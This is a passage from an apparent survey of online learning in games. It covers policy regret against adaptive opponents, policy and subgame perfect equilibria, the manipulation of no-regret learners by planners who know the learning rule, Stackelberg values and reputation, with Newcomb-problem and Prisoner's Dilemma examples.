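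Arora and colleagues did not know whether these rates were the best possible. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) answered much of the question for environments whose losses may drift. An adversary with bounded memory can force a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ even if the learner has full feedback. If the only memory is a switching cost, the rate is $\sqrt T$ with full feedback but still $T^{2/3}$ with bandit feedback. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, ten times $\sqrt T$.

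Dividing the rounds into blocks also works with more demanding comparators. If the comparator may change its action up to s times, the bound increases by sτ, since each change affects at most one block. Arora and colleagues also define a policy version of swap regret, in which the learner replaces each action with another wherever it occurs and the environment responds to the altered sequence. Their bound for this version has the same form.

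### Environments in which the two regrets conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that in some environments no learner can have both low policy regret and low external regret, so achieving the first does not guarantee the second. For example, suppose there are two actions, A and B. After two rounds of A, playing A again gives a reward of 1/2 and playing B gives a reward of 1. Every other move gives 0.

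Always playing A earns 1/2 per round, the most that any sequence can average, so it has no policy regret. But given that history, B would have earned 1 in nearly every round, so the external regret is 1/2 per round. To avoid external regret, the learner must almost never play A three times in a row. It can then earn a reward only by playing A, A, B, which earns 1 over three rounds, so it averages at most 1/3 per round and has a policy regret of at least 1/6 per round. The paper's proof gives such a learner a reward near zero, which is too low, but the theorem holds with the corrected figure. The predictor that expects a repetition creates the same conflict, because the two regrets there always add up to 5.

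The paper argues that real opponents, unlike an adversary built to create this conflict, usually have interests of their own. It studies two players who each use a stable no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose policy hardly changes when the opponent's last few actions are changed. Hedge and Exp3 are stable because their learning rates are small. If one player's last $m$ actions had been different, the other player's policy would differ by at most about $m/\sqrt T$ in each round, or $m\sqrt T$ in total over the game. Each player's policy regret therefore exceeds their external regret by at most a constant multiple of $m\sqrt T$, and both regrets per round tend to zero as $T$ grows.

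This theorem uses a weaker form of policy regret, which in each round replaces only the last m actions. In a game of 10,000 rounds, changing ten actions would shift a Hedge opponent's policy by at most about 0.1. The regret is low because the opponent barely responds within those m rounds. The measure does not count the full response that the same opponent could make over thousands of rounds. Liu and colleagues object that an opponent insensitive to recent play is a poor model of an adaptive one.

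### Policy equilibria

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by switching to a fixed action if the others carry on as before. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* introduces an equilibrium for players who expect a response. If each player remembers one round, player 1's behaviour is a function f from player 2's last action to player 1's next one, and player 2's is a function g in the other direction. Let π be a joint distribution over such pairs of functions. Drawing a pair from π in every round produces long-run frequencies σ of the joint actions. If player 1 switched to always playing a, player 2 would respond with g(a). The distribution π is a policy equilibrium if it allows some σ for which

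$$\mathbb E_{(a',b')\sim\sigma}\,u_1(a',b')\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{(f,g)\sim\pi}\,u_1(a,g(a))\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

and the same holds for player 2.

When both players have vanishing policy regret, the frequencies of their play, together with what each deviation would have led to, converge to the set that policy equilibria allow. Every coarse correlated equilibrium can arise this way, because some pair of stable no-regret algorithms converges to it.

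The converse fails. In the paper's example, player 1 receives:

| | Player 2 plays c | Player 2 plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays b | 1 | 0 |

Player 2 always gets 1, and responds to a with c and to b with d in the next round. If player 1 always plays a, they get 3/4 per round. Switching permanently to b would give them 1 for one round and 0 afterwards, so the repeated play of a and c is a policy equilibrium. It is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because b would give player 1 an extra 1/4 per round if player 2 kept playing c.

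In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, but two players who copy each other's last move can cooperate forever in a policy equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a policy equilibrium, so low policy regret allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

### Opponents who respond to whole policies

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to Markov games, where the players' actions also move them between states. The game consists of T episodes of H steps each. For each episode, the learner chooses a policy that covers every state and step. The opponent responds to the learner's policies in the last m episodes, including the current one. With m = 1, the opponent is a predictor that responds only to the current policy.

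They prove that three features of an opponent can each defeat a learner:

- An opponent with unlimited memory can make policy regret grow in proportion to T, as in the simpler problem.
- An opponent who ignores the learner but changes their own behaviour arbitrarily between episodes can make the necessary number of episodes grow exponentially with H.
- An opponent who remembers only the current policy and follows a fixed rule can still cause a policy regret of the order of T until T exceeds the number of policies. If the rule is arbitrary, the response to one policy provides no information about the response to any other, so the learner may have to try them all.

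With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{30}$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent: if two policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state and step, the opponent responds identically to both there. The learner then needs to learn only one response for each combination of step, state and action, or 200 in this example. For consistent opponents with a fixed rule, they give algorithms whose policy regret grows like $\sqrt T$. When the opponent remembers earlier episodes, the algorithm changes its policy rarely, much as the block method does.

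The repeated Newcomb problem has one state and one step, so every predictor with a fixed rule is consistent. Such a learner therefore finds out that one-boxing is better. In larger problems, consistency is a strong assumption. For example, it excludes drivers who cut off a car on the motorway because they know it drives carefully in town. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider consistency natural for self-interested opponents but do not know the weakest sufficient condition. Their algorithms also search the whole set of policies, which takes too long unless the problem is very small.

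### Repeated Policy Regret and tit-for-tat

The measures so far mostly use comparators that take one action throughout, or follow one policy. Liu and colleagues allow more capable ones. In their model, each player has a strategy in every round, which is a rule that assigns a policy to each possible history of play. Let $U_T(\sigma,\rho)$ be player 1's expected total reward when player 1 uses the sequence of strategies σ and the opponents use ρ. Repeated Policy Regret is

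$$\max_{\hat\sigma\in C}\,U_T(\hat\sigma,\rho)-U_T(\sigma,\rho),$$

where C is the set of permitted comparators. The opponents' strategies stay the same in both terms, but their actions may differ, because those strategies respond to a different history. The comparator may itself respond to the history and may change over time.

In one iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 per round and mutual defection gives each 0.2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate every round, so each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, or 4,000 after 10,000 rounds.

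Now let the opponent respond. If player 1 defects for k rounds and then cooperates again, they earn 1 in the first of these rounds, 0.2 in each of the next k − 1 and 0 in the round when they return to cooperation. By cooperating throughout, they would have earned 0.6 in each of the k + 1 rounds. The difference is

$$\big[1+0.2(k-1)+0\big]-0.6(k+1)=0.2-0.4k,$$

which is negative for every k. Defection pays only in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate, and the gain is then 0.4. The Repeated Policy Regret of tit-for-tat is therefore 0.4 in total, however long the game is.

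The long-run averages per round for player 1 are:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Reward | External regret | Policy regret | Repeated Policy Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who provokes a tit-for-tat opponent into permanent defection has zero external regret, but the other two measures count the lost cooperation against that player. Two players who always defect score perfectly on all three measures, since neither could do better against an opponent who always defects.

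### What the players must forget

An unrestricted comparator is too strong, so Liu and colleagues ask which restrictions are necessary. They show that three are, giving for each a game in which regret grows in proportion to T without that restriction.

The comparator must not change its strategy too much over time. Suppose player 1 guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show, earning 1 for a correct guess. If the opponent always shows the side player 1 is less likely to guess, player 1 averages at most 1/2, while a comparator that can change freely from round to round guesses right every time.

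The comparator must also not have perfect memory of the history. Otherwise, a single unchanging strategy could use the length of the history to identify the current round and prescribe the right guess for each round, which would defeat the first restriction.

The third restriction applies to the opponent's memory. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The opponent has two additional moves, which they use as signals in round 1. After the first signal, they copy player 1's opening action in round 2, and after the second they do the opposite. They then repeat their round 2 move forever. Because the opponent knows player 1's algorithm, they can pick the signal that makes permanent defection at least 50 per cent likely. Player 1 then averages at most 2.5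 per round, while the right fixed action would have made the opponent cooperate permanently and earned at least 3.

This opponent never looks back more than one round. But their own last move carries information forward from earlier rounds, so an early mistake can have permanent effects, just like the first move in the environment with unlimited memory. Limiting how many rounds the opponent can remember is therefore not enough to prevent such effects. The block method avoids this problem by making a stronger assumption, that the *rewards* depend only on the learner's actions from a limited number of recent rounds.

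Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of old events to fade. If two histories agree in their last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be at least $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. With γ = 1/8, the factor is 7/8 when the histories have nothing in common, 63/64 when the last round agrees, and 511/512 when the last two do.

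Tit-for-tat violates this condition because it cooperates with probability 1 after one history and 0 after another. The regret calculation is still correct, but the algorithms have no guarantee against a strict tit-for-tat opponent.

### Three algorithms

Repeated Policy Regret is hard to minimise because the chance of a history is a product of probabilities from successive rounds. This makes the problem non-convex, so a strategy that no small change would improve may still be far from the best. Liu and colleagues propose three ways around this, all of which use the opponents' whole strategies after each round, including how the opponents would have responded to histories that did not occur.

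The first algorithm assumes an oracle that can solve non-convex problems. In each round, it uses the oracle to find the strategy that would have done best so far, after adding random noise to the comparison. It restarts regularly to keep up with a changing comparator. If $P$ is the total amount by which the comparator may change, the regret grows like $T^{0.8}P^{0.2}$, apart from small errors due to the oracle and to ignoring old history. This shows that fading memory and a slowly changing comparator are sufficient, but in practice the oracle may need far too much computation.

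The second algorithm uses a different measure, Local Repeated Policy Regret, which considers deviations in one round at a time. The player changes their strategy in that round, keeps their own strategy unchanged in all the others, and counts the effect on every later reward. The measure then adds up the gains over all rounds. This makes the objective linear in each round's strategy, so the player can improve it by gradient steps. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of past rounds the algorithm takes into account.

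This algorithm's guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game, which leaves little room for reciprocity. If an opponent considers only the player's last action, the opponent's probability of cooperating can be at most 1/15 higher after the player cooperates than after the player defects, for example 8/15 instead of 7/15. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this difference adds at most about 0.05 to the player's payoff, whereas cooperating gives up at least 0.2. Defection is therefore still the best response to any such opponent.

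The third algorithm minimises Repeated Policy Regret itself but requires the opponents to change their strategies slowly. It treats the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game and chooses how often each combination of state and actions should occur, because the average reward is linear in these frequencies. The frequencies also depend on the opponents' current strategies, which the player does not know. The algorithm therefore corrects its choice after each round to keep the opponents' assumed behaviour close to their actual behaviour. To bring the average regret down to ε, it needs on the order of $\Delta/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, where Δ is the total change in the strategies of the opponents and the comparator.

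Its condition on memory is also weaker. Every player may remember exactly M rounds but must take each action with some minimum probability after every history. This allows an opponent who follows tit-for-tat with 95 per cent probability and does the opposite otherwise. Against that opponent, cooperating lowers the current reward by at most 0.4 and raises the expected reward in the next round by at least 0.54, so a player who uses the third algorithm will learn to cooperate nearly as often as the minimum probabilities permit.

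### Subgame perfect equilibria and the Stag Hunt

Liu and colleagues let the players learn for a fixed number of rounds and then repeat the resulting sequence of strategies forever. They prove that if every player has low Repeated Policy Regret, this is approximately a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain much by deviating after any history, even one the players would not normally reach. The result covers only deviations that change slowly over time.

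Low regret from the start of the game does not guarantee subgame perfection. Mutual tit-for-tat has almost no regret, but after a single defection the players would take turns defecting and average 0.5 each, although either could restore cooperation and average 0.6 by cooperating once out of turn. The theorem rules out such cases by requiring the minimum probabilities from the third algorithm, which ensure that every history can occur and that its influence fades.

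Low Local Repeated Policy Regret would also lead to a subgame perfect equilibrium, but only if it held against comparators that may change without limit. The second algorithm does not achieve this. Liu and colleagues give a separate algorithm for a correlated version of the equilibrium. Its error shrinks like $T^{-2/7}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,000 times as many rounds.

They tested the second algorithm on the Stag Hunt, a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. Player 1 receives the following, and player 2's payoffs mirror these:

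| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 1 | 0.1 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Hunting stag is better only if the other player does so with probability above 2/3. If two players without memory follow the gradient of their current reward in small steps, they will both end up hunting stag only if their initial probabilities of doing so add up to more than 4/3. From a uniformly random start, this happens in 2/9 of cases, and the average final reward over all starts is about 0.61.

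Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 games of 100,000 iterations each, from random initial strategies and with a learning rate of 0.01. Both players minimised Local Repeated Policy Regret with a memory of one, two or three rounds. They report that with this method the players reached the better equilibrium, in which each earns 1, more often. A player with memory takes into account that hunting stag now can make the other player more likely to do so later. The theorems do not predict which equilibrium the players reach, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether one can prove that low Repeated Policy Regret selects the better equilibrium in games with a suitable payoff structure.

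## Opponents who know the learning rule

A learner may face an opponent who knows how it learns and plans many rounds ahead. A seller dealing with an automated bidder, for example, can choose today's prices for their effect on tomorrow's bids. Such an opponent, called a planner here, pursues its own payoff, which may help or harm the learner. The usual benchmark for a planner's payoff is what it would get by announcing its policy and letting the other player respond.

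### Stackelberg value

A player's Stackelberg value is the best payoff it can get by committing to a policy that the other player sees and best-responds to. The running example becomes a two-player game if the predictor earns 1 for each correct forecast. In each cell, the agent's payoff comes first.

| | Predictor fills the opaque box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
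| Two-boxing | 15, 0 | 5, 1 |

Without commitment, the agent prefers two-boxing whatever the predictor does, so the box stays empty and the agent earns 5. Now suppose the agent commits to one-boxing with probability p. The predictor earns p on average by filling the box and 1 − p by leaving it empty, so it fills the box whenever p is above 1/2. The agent then earns

$$10p+15(1-p)=15-5p.$$

Always one-boxing gives the agent 10, but one-boxing only slightly more than half the time gives it almost 12.5. The agent's Stackelberg value is exactly 12.5, since the definition resolves the predictor's tie at 1/2 in the agent's favour. Always one-boxing was the best policy against the predictors in earlier sections because they filled the box with probability p. This predictor always forecasts the more likely choice, so the agent can two-box almost half the time and still find the box full.

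### What a planner can guarantee

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that a planner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, so no mixture of the other actions always does at least as well. The planner plays its Stackelberg policy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Every other action then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with low regret can't take such actions often.

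For example, suppose the agent is the planner and one-boxes 51 per cent of the time, while the predictor learns with Hedge. Leaving the box empty earns the predictor 0.02 less per round, on average, than filling it. Over a million rounds, Hedge's regret is at most about 589, so the predictor leaves the box empty in at most about 29,400 rounds on average, or 3 per cent. The agent therefore earns at least 12.1 per round. The agent needs to know both players' payoffs to find this policy, but all it needs to know about the learning rule is that it has low regret.

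Deng and colleagues prove that the planner can't get more than the Stackelberg value if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has only two actions.

### Pushing a learner that follows past averages

With three actions, a learner can have low external regret and still give a planner much more than the planner's Stackelberg value. The learners at risk are mean-based, meaning that they rarely take an action whose total reward so far is well below another's. Formally, if one action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner takes the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Hedge and Exp3, with the usual settings, are mean-based.

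Deng and colleagues use a game like this one, in which the planner's payoff comes first:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Top | 0, 0.15 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's Stackelberg value is 0. The planner gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the planner loses 2. If it commits to Bottom at most half the time, its average payoff is at most 0 whatever the learner does.

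A planner who changes its policy over time can do better. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and the learner always takes the action with the highest total so far, starting with Left. The planner plays Top ten times and then Bottom ten times.

| Round | Planner | Learner's totals for Left, Middle, Right | Learner | Planner earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 0, 0, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.15 |
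| 2 | Top | 0.15, −1, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3–10 | Top | Left rises, Middle falls | Left | 0 each | 0.15 each |
| 11 | Bottom | 1.5, −10, 0 | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | Bottom | 0.5, −9, 0 | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | Bottom | −0.5, −8, 0 | Right | 2 | 0 |
| 14–19 | Bottom | Left falls, Middle rises | Right | 2 each | 0 each |
| 20 | Bottom | −7.5, −1, 0 | Right | 2 | 0 |

The first ten rounds give Middle such a bad record that the learner avoids it for the rest of the game, although Middle is the best response to Bottom. The planner earns 16, or 0.8 per round. The learner earns −0.5 and the best fixed action would have earned 0, so the learner's external regret is 0.5 in total. Its swap regret is 8.5, because it would have gained 8 by playing Middle in the rounds where it played Right and 0.5 by playing Right in the rounds where it played Left.

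Randomising doesn't prevent this. If the planner plays Top for half of 10,000 rounds and then Bottom for the other half, it averages about 0.77 per round against Hedge, whose external regret stays below 0.015 per round. If the 0.15 in the table shrinks slowly enough as the game gets longer, the planner's average approaches 1. The planner has to know both players' payoffs, the length of the game and that the learner is mean-based. It doesn't need to know the exact algorithm or observe the learner's actions.

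Braverman and colleagues showed earlier that a seller facing a mean-based bidder can extract the bidder's entire surplus, which is more than the best fixed auction would yield (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

### Why low swap regret protects the learner

A learner with low swap regret would not follow this path. Hartline explains that such a learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action it takes. When it first switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Middle is ahead after one round of Bottom.

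The general proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner takes action b, $\alpha^b$ the planner's frequencies of play in those rounds, and $\rho_b$ how much more per round the learner could have earned in them with its best replacement for b. If $\rho_b$ is zero, b is a best response to $\alpha^b$. The planner could then have committed to $\alpha^b$ and received the same payoff, so it cannot have earned more than its Stackelberg value V in those rounds. If $\rho_b$ is small, it can have earned only slightly more:

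$$\sum_b \beta_b\,u(\alpha^b,b)\;\le\;\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)\;=\;V+Cr,$$

where u is the planner's payoff, r is the learner's average swap regret and C is a constant that depends on the game. The cap holds even if the planner knows the algorithm and both players' payoffs.

Protection can take many rounds if C is large. In an example from Hartline, the planner earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if the planner plays Up and the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, since the learner's best response to Up is Right. But if Hedge is tuned for 10,000 rounds, it shifts away from Left so slowly that a planner who always plays Up earns about 0.26 per round. Bringing this down to 0.01 takes nearly nine million rounds.

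Weaker guarantees don't protect the learner in every game. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game with three actions per player in which the learner has low external regret over every interval of rounds, not just over the whole game. A planner who changes its action at the right moments still earns 1/2 per round, although its Stackelberg value is 1/3. The paper also points out that in some games a planner can exploit a learner that never randomises. For example, if the planner wins 1 whenever its action differs from the learner's, it earns 1 in every round against such a learner, twice its Stackelberg value of 1/2.

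*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) shows that a suitable version of any algorithm from a broad class of simple no-regret methods can protect a bidder in repeated first-price auctions, even without low swap regret. In games with private information or several moves, however, ordinary swap regret is too weak. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) uses a stronger measure, profile swap regret, for a class of such games.

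A learner with a limited budget for the whole game can't guarantee low regret against every sequence of play, because it doesn't know whether to spend now or save. Fikioris and colleagues nevertheless give an efficient algorithm that keeps any planner's gains close to a version of the Stackelberg value that takes budgets into account. The planner's total gain above this value grows at most like $\sqrt T$, even if the planner knows the algorithm. The learner needs to see the payoff each of its own actions would have brought and how much of the budget it would have used, but not the planner's payoffs.

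### Several learners

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that low swap regret no longer prevents manipulation when a planner faces two or more learners. The planner can gain by changing its policy over time even if every learner has low swap regret. In this setting, the planner sees every learner's policy before acting. The learners know one another's payoffs but not the planner's, and they draw their actions independently.

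Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that remove this gain and give each learner low swap regret if all the learners follow them. Against a planner with a fixed policy, the learners settle on Nash equilibria of the game among themselves. The algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and no method can avoid this computational burden in general unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute.

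Facing more learners can also be bad for the planner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the planner gets less than its Stackelberg value, which assumes that the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium. The planner can still guarantee a lower value that allows for correlated responses.

### How much a planner can gain

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) uses an optimisation problem to find the most a planner could gain on average against any no-regret learner. The problem is to maximise the planner's average payoff over all joint distributions of play from which the learner would not gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. In the game with Top and Bottom, the best distribution for the planner has Top and Left played together 47 per cent of the time and Bottom and Right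 53 per cent, which gives the planner about 1.07 per round.

In every game, some no-regret algorithm lets a planner reach this limit. The algorithm follows a schedule that produces the desired distribution, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the planner departs from the schedule too often. The planner therefore has to know this particular algorithm. Mean-based learners can be harder to exploit because they almost never take a dominated action (one that is always worse than some alternative). Brown and colleagues give games in which a planner could exceed its Stackelberg value against some no-regret learner but not against a mean-based one.

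A planner facing a given mean-based learner has to steer the learner's running totals. Deng and colleagues treat these totals as the learner's state and the planner's moves as a path through the possible states, but left open how to find the best path. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that finding it is hard even for a planner who knows both players' payoffs and the exact update rule. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence's payoff. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out exploitation in small games such as the one above. Planning is easy in zero-sum games, where playing a best response to the learner's current policy in each round is nearly optimal.

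A planner who knows only its own payoffs has to find its Stackelberg policy by experiment, trying one policy long enough to see which action the learner settles on and then trying another. Against a mean-based learner, each new trial has to outweigh the entire history before it. If each trial doubles the length of the history, twenty trials make it about a million times longer. Brown and colleagues construct games in which a planner with M actions needs exponentially many rounds in M to find its Stackelberg policy against a particular mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against any learner with low swap regret. A learner with low swap regret, though it resists manipulation, may therefore be easier to lead to the Stackelberg outcome.

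### Reputation

A player can also benefit from being predictable. In the running example, the agent gains by committing to one-box if the predictor believes the commitment. A reputation can take the place of a public commitment, as Levine and Fudenberg showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), which studies a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. Wolitzky's lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024) sets out the standard version, in which each opponent plays once, sees all past actions and assigns positive probability to the long-lived player being a type that always takes its Stackelberg action. The Stackelberg action is the single action the player would most like to commit to.

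In the running example, that action is one-boxing. Suppose a new predictor arrives each round, and the first gives a probability of 1/1000 to the agent being a type that always one-boxes. A predictor leaves the box empty only if it thinks the agent will one-box with probability at most 1/2. If the agent one-boxes anyway, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{committed}\mid\text{one-boxed})=\frac{\Pr(\text{committed})}{\Pr(\text{one-boxes})}\;\ge\;2\Pr(\text{committed}).$$

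A probability of 1/1000 can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so an agent that always one-boxes finds the box empty at most nine times.

In the worst case, those are the first nine rounds. If the discount factor is g, always one-boxing then earns an average of $10g^9$ per round. With g = 0.99 this is about 9.1, and the agent must get at least this much in any Nash equilibrium, since it could one-box in every round. With g = 0.9 it is only 3.9, less than the 5 from always two-boxing, so the agent has to be patient. The predictors need to know the agent's record, but not its learning rule. They may never become convinced that the agent is the committed type, as Wolitzky points out, but they do come to expect one-boxing.

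In 1992, Levine and Fudenberg extended the theorem to random policies and imperfectly observed actions. If the predictors also give some probability to a type that one-boxes 51 per cent of the time, a patient enough agent can get close to 12.45.

The theorem concerns only the agent's discounted payoff from the start, which depends mostly on early rounds. When opponents see only noisy signals of the agent's actions, its reputation can eventually disappear, because the agent gains by occasionally breaking its habit. Patient opponents are harder to convince than a series of short-lived ones. In Wolitzky's example, an opponent suspects that the agent will keep taking its Stackelberg action only until the opponent starts to cooperate, and will then punish the opponent. If the opponent never cooperates, past play cannot refute this suspicion. When both players are equally patient, both can end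 up with almost nothing, even in a game where they want the same outcome.

### Why a no-regret learner does not build a reputation

The agent in the running example must keep one-boxing to build a reputation. A no-regret learner almost entirely stops one-boxing, because external regret ignores how each choice affects later predictors. The first time it two-boxes, it also proves to every later predictor that it is not the type that always one-boxes.

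In other games, the Stackelberg action may itself have no regret once the opponents respond to it. In a coordination game from Wolitzky, the long-lived player gets 2 if both players choose B, 1 if both choose O, and 0 if they choose differently, while the opponents prefer to coordinate on O. The Stackelberg action is B. But if the opponents start by choosing O, then O gives Hedge a higher payoff than B, so Hedge moves towards O before it can establish a reputation for choosing B.

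### Choosing an algorithm to be known by

A learner whose algorithm is public has in effect committed to a strategy, even if nobody intended this. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) consider a learner facing a planner, an opponent who knows the algorithm and plays whatever sequence of actions is best for itself. They ask which algorithm the learner should choose when it doesn't know the planner's payoffs. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible planner and clearly better against some.

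Hedge fails this test in some games, but every algorithm with low swap regret passes it. All such algorithms are equivalent for the planner, because it can bring about the same set of long-run joint frequencies of play against each of them. An algorithm that passes the test can still do worse than another against a particular planner. In the running example, a learner with low swap regret earns 5 against the predictor who is paid for accuracy, while an agent committed to one-boxing 51 per cent of the time earns 12.45. Against a planner who always prefers an empty box, the learner would still earn 5, but the committed agent would earn only about 2.45. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider also mention earlier work on contracts in which both sides gain if the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate.

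A learner that has some idea of the planner's payoffs can choose its algorithm accordingly. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider assume the learner knows the probability of each of several possible payoff functions. They show how to construct the best no-regret algorithm efficiently. This algorithm offers each kind of planner a particular pattern of play and switches to low-swap-regret learning if the planner departs from it. Requiring low regret can reduce the agent's payoff substantially, by 7.45 per round in the running example. Without this requirement, they can find a nearly optimal algorithm, but they can do so quickly only if the game or the number of possible planners is small.

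Brown and colleagues consider what happens when both players choose their algorithms in advance. Two algorithms with low swap regret are a stable choice only if some correlated equilibrium gives each player its Stackelberg value. In the running example, the only correlated equilibrium is two-boxing with an empty box, so the agent would gain by switching to a fixed commitment. In almost all games in which every Nash equilibrium requires randomisation, at least one player would also gain by switching, but it would need to know both players' payoffs to find the right commitment. Zero-sum games, including *Death in Damascus* when Death also learns, are an exception because each player already gets its Stackelberg value in equilibrium.

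## Learning over whole policies

An agent that commits to a policy receives the reward that policy produces after the other side responds to it. A learner can get the same benefit by treating whole policies as its options. In each round, it picks a policy, draws an action from it and records the reward for the policy rather than for the action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* motivates this more direct evaluation of policies with the theorem that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies.

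### Eleven policies

In the running example, suppose the learner chooses among eleven policies, which one-box with probability p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The predictor reads the policy in use and fills the opaque box with probability p. The policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, but the reward in a single round has variance 125p(1 − p) because the prediction and the action are both random. The last row gives the standard error of the average reward after 200 rounds.

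| p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Standard error | 0 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0 |

A simple learner uses each policy for 200 rounds and then keeps the one with the highest average payoff. Always one-boxing averages exactly 10. The policy with p = 0.9 can beat that only by exceeding its own expected average by more than two standard errors, so the learner ends up always one-boxing in about 98 per cent of runs. In nearly all the others it settles on p = 0.9, which earns 0.5 less per round on average. The 2,200 trial rounds earn 5,500 less than always one-boxing, or 0.055 less per round over 100,000 rounds.

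This works because the environment is oblivious once the options are policies. The reward of policy p reflects the effect of the prediction that p causes and doesn't depend on the learner's earlier choices. External regret over policies is therefore the shortfall, 5 − 5p, and any bandit algorithm with low external regret will reduce it.

The learner doesn't need to know the predictor's rule. Suppose it faces the predictor who is paid for accuracy and fills the box only when p is above 1/2. On the same grid, the learner finds p = 0.6, which earns 12 per round. On a grid of 101 values it finds p = 0.51, which earns 12.45, close to the Stackelberg value of 12.5.

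### The predictor has to respond to each trial

The method fails if the predictor doesn't respond to the policy on trial. Exp3, for instance, would draw one of the eleven policies at random in each round. If the predictor reads the algorithm but can't foresee this draw, it knows only the overall probability of one-boxing, m. The box is then full with probability m whichever policy the learner draws, and policy p earns

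$$10m+5(1-p).$$

Lower values of p now always score better, so the learner ends up two-boxing, just as it would if it learned over actions. A fixed schedule of trials avoids this, because a predictor who reads the algorithm can tell which policy the learner will try in each round.

A predictor that extrapolates from past play needs time to adjust to a new policy. If it uses the last ten rounds, the previous policy affects only the first 5 per cent of a 200-round trial, but a one-round trial would mostly measure the response to earlier policies. The trial of careful driving described earlier has the same weakness as the one-round trial, because the other drivers don't know which style is on trial.

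### The cost of a finer grid

The best policy may lie between two points of the grid. A finer grid reduces this error but adds policies to try. With K policies on a line, a good bandit algorithm has a regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$ against the best of them. If similar policies earn similar rewards, the gap between the best policy on the grid and the best policy overall adds about $T/K$. The sum is smallest when K is about $T^{1/3}$, and the regret then grows like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, this means about 100 policies and a regret of about 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

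According to *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013), Agrawal first formulated this one-dimensional problem in 1995, and several authors later solved it up to logarithmic factors. The $T^{2/3}$ rate is nearly the best possible when a learner knows only that the reward changes smoothly and sees only the reward of the policy it tries.

Most policies have more than one adjustable probability. With d of them, a grid with spacing s has about $(1/s)^d$ points, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a regret of order

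$$T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}.$$

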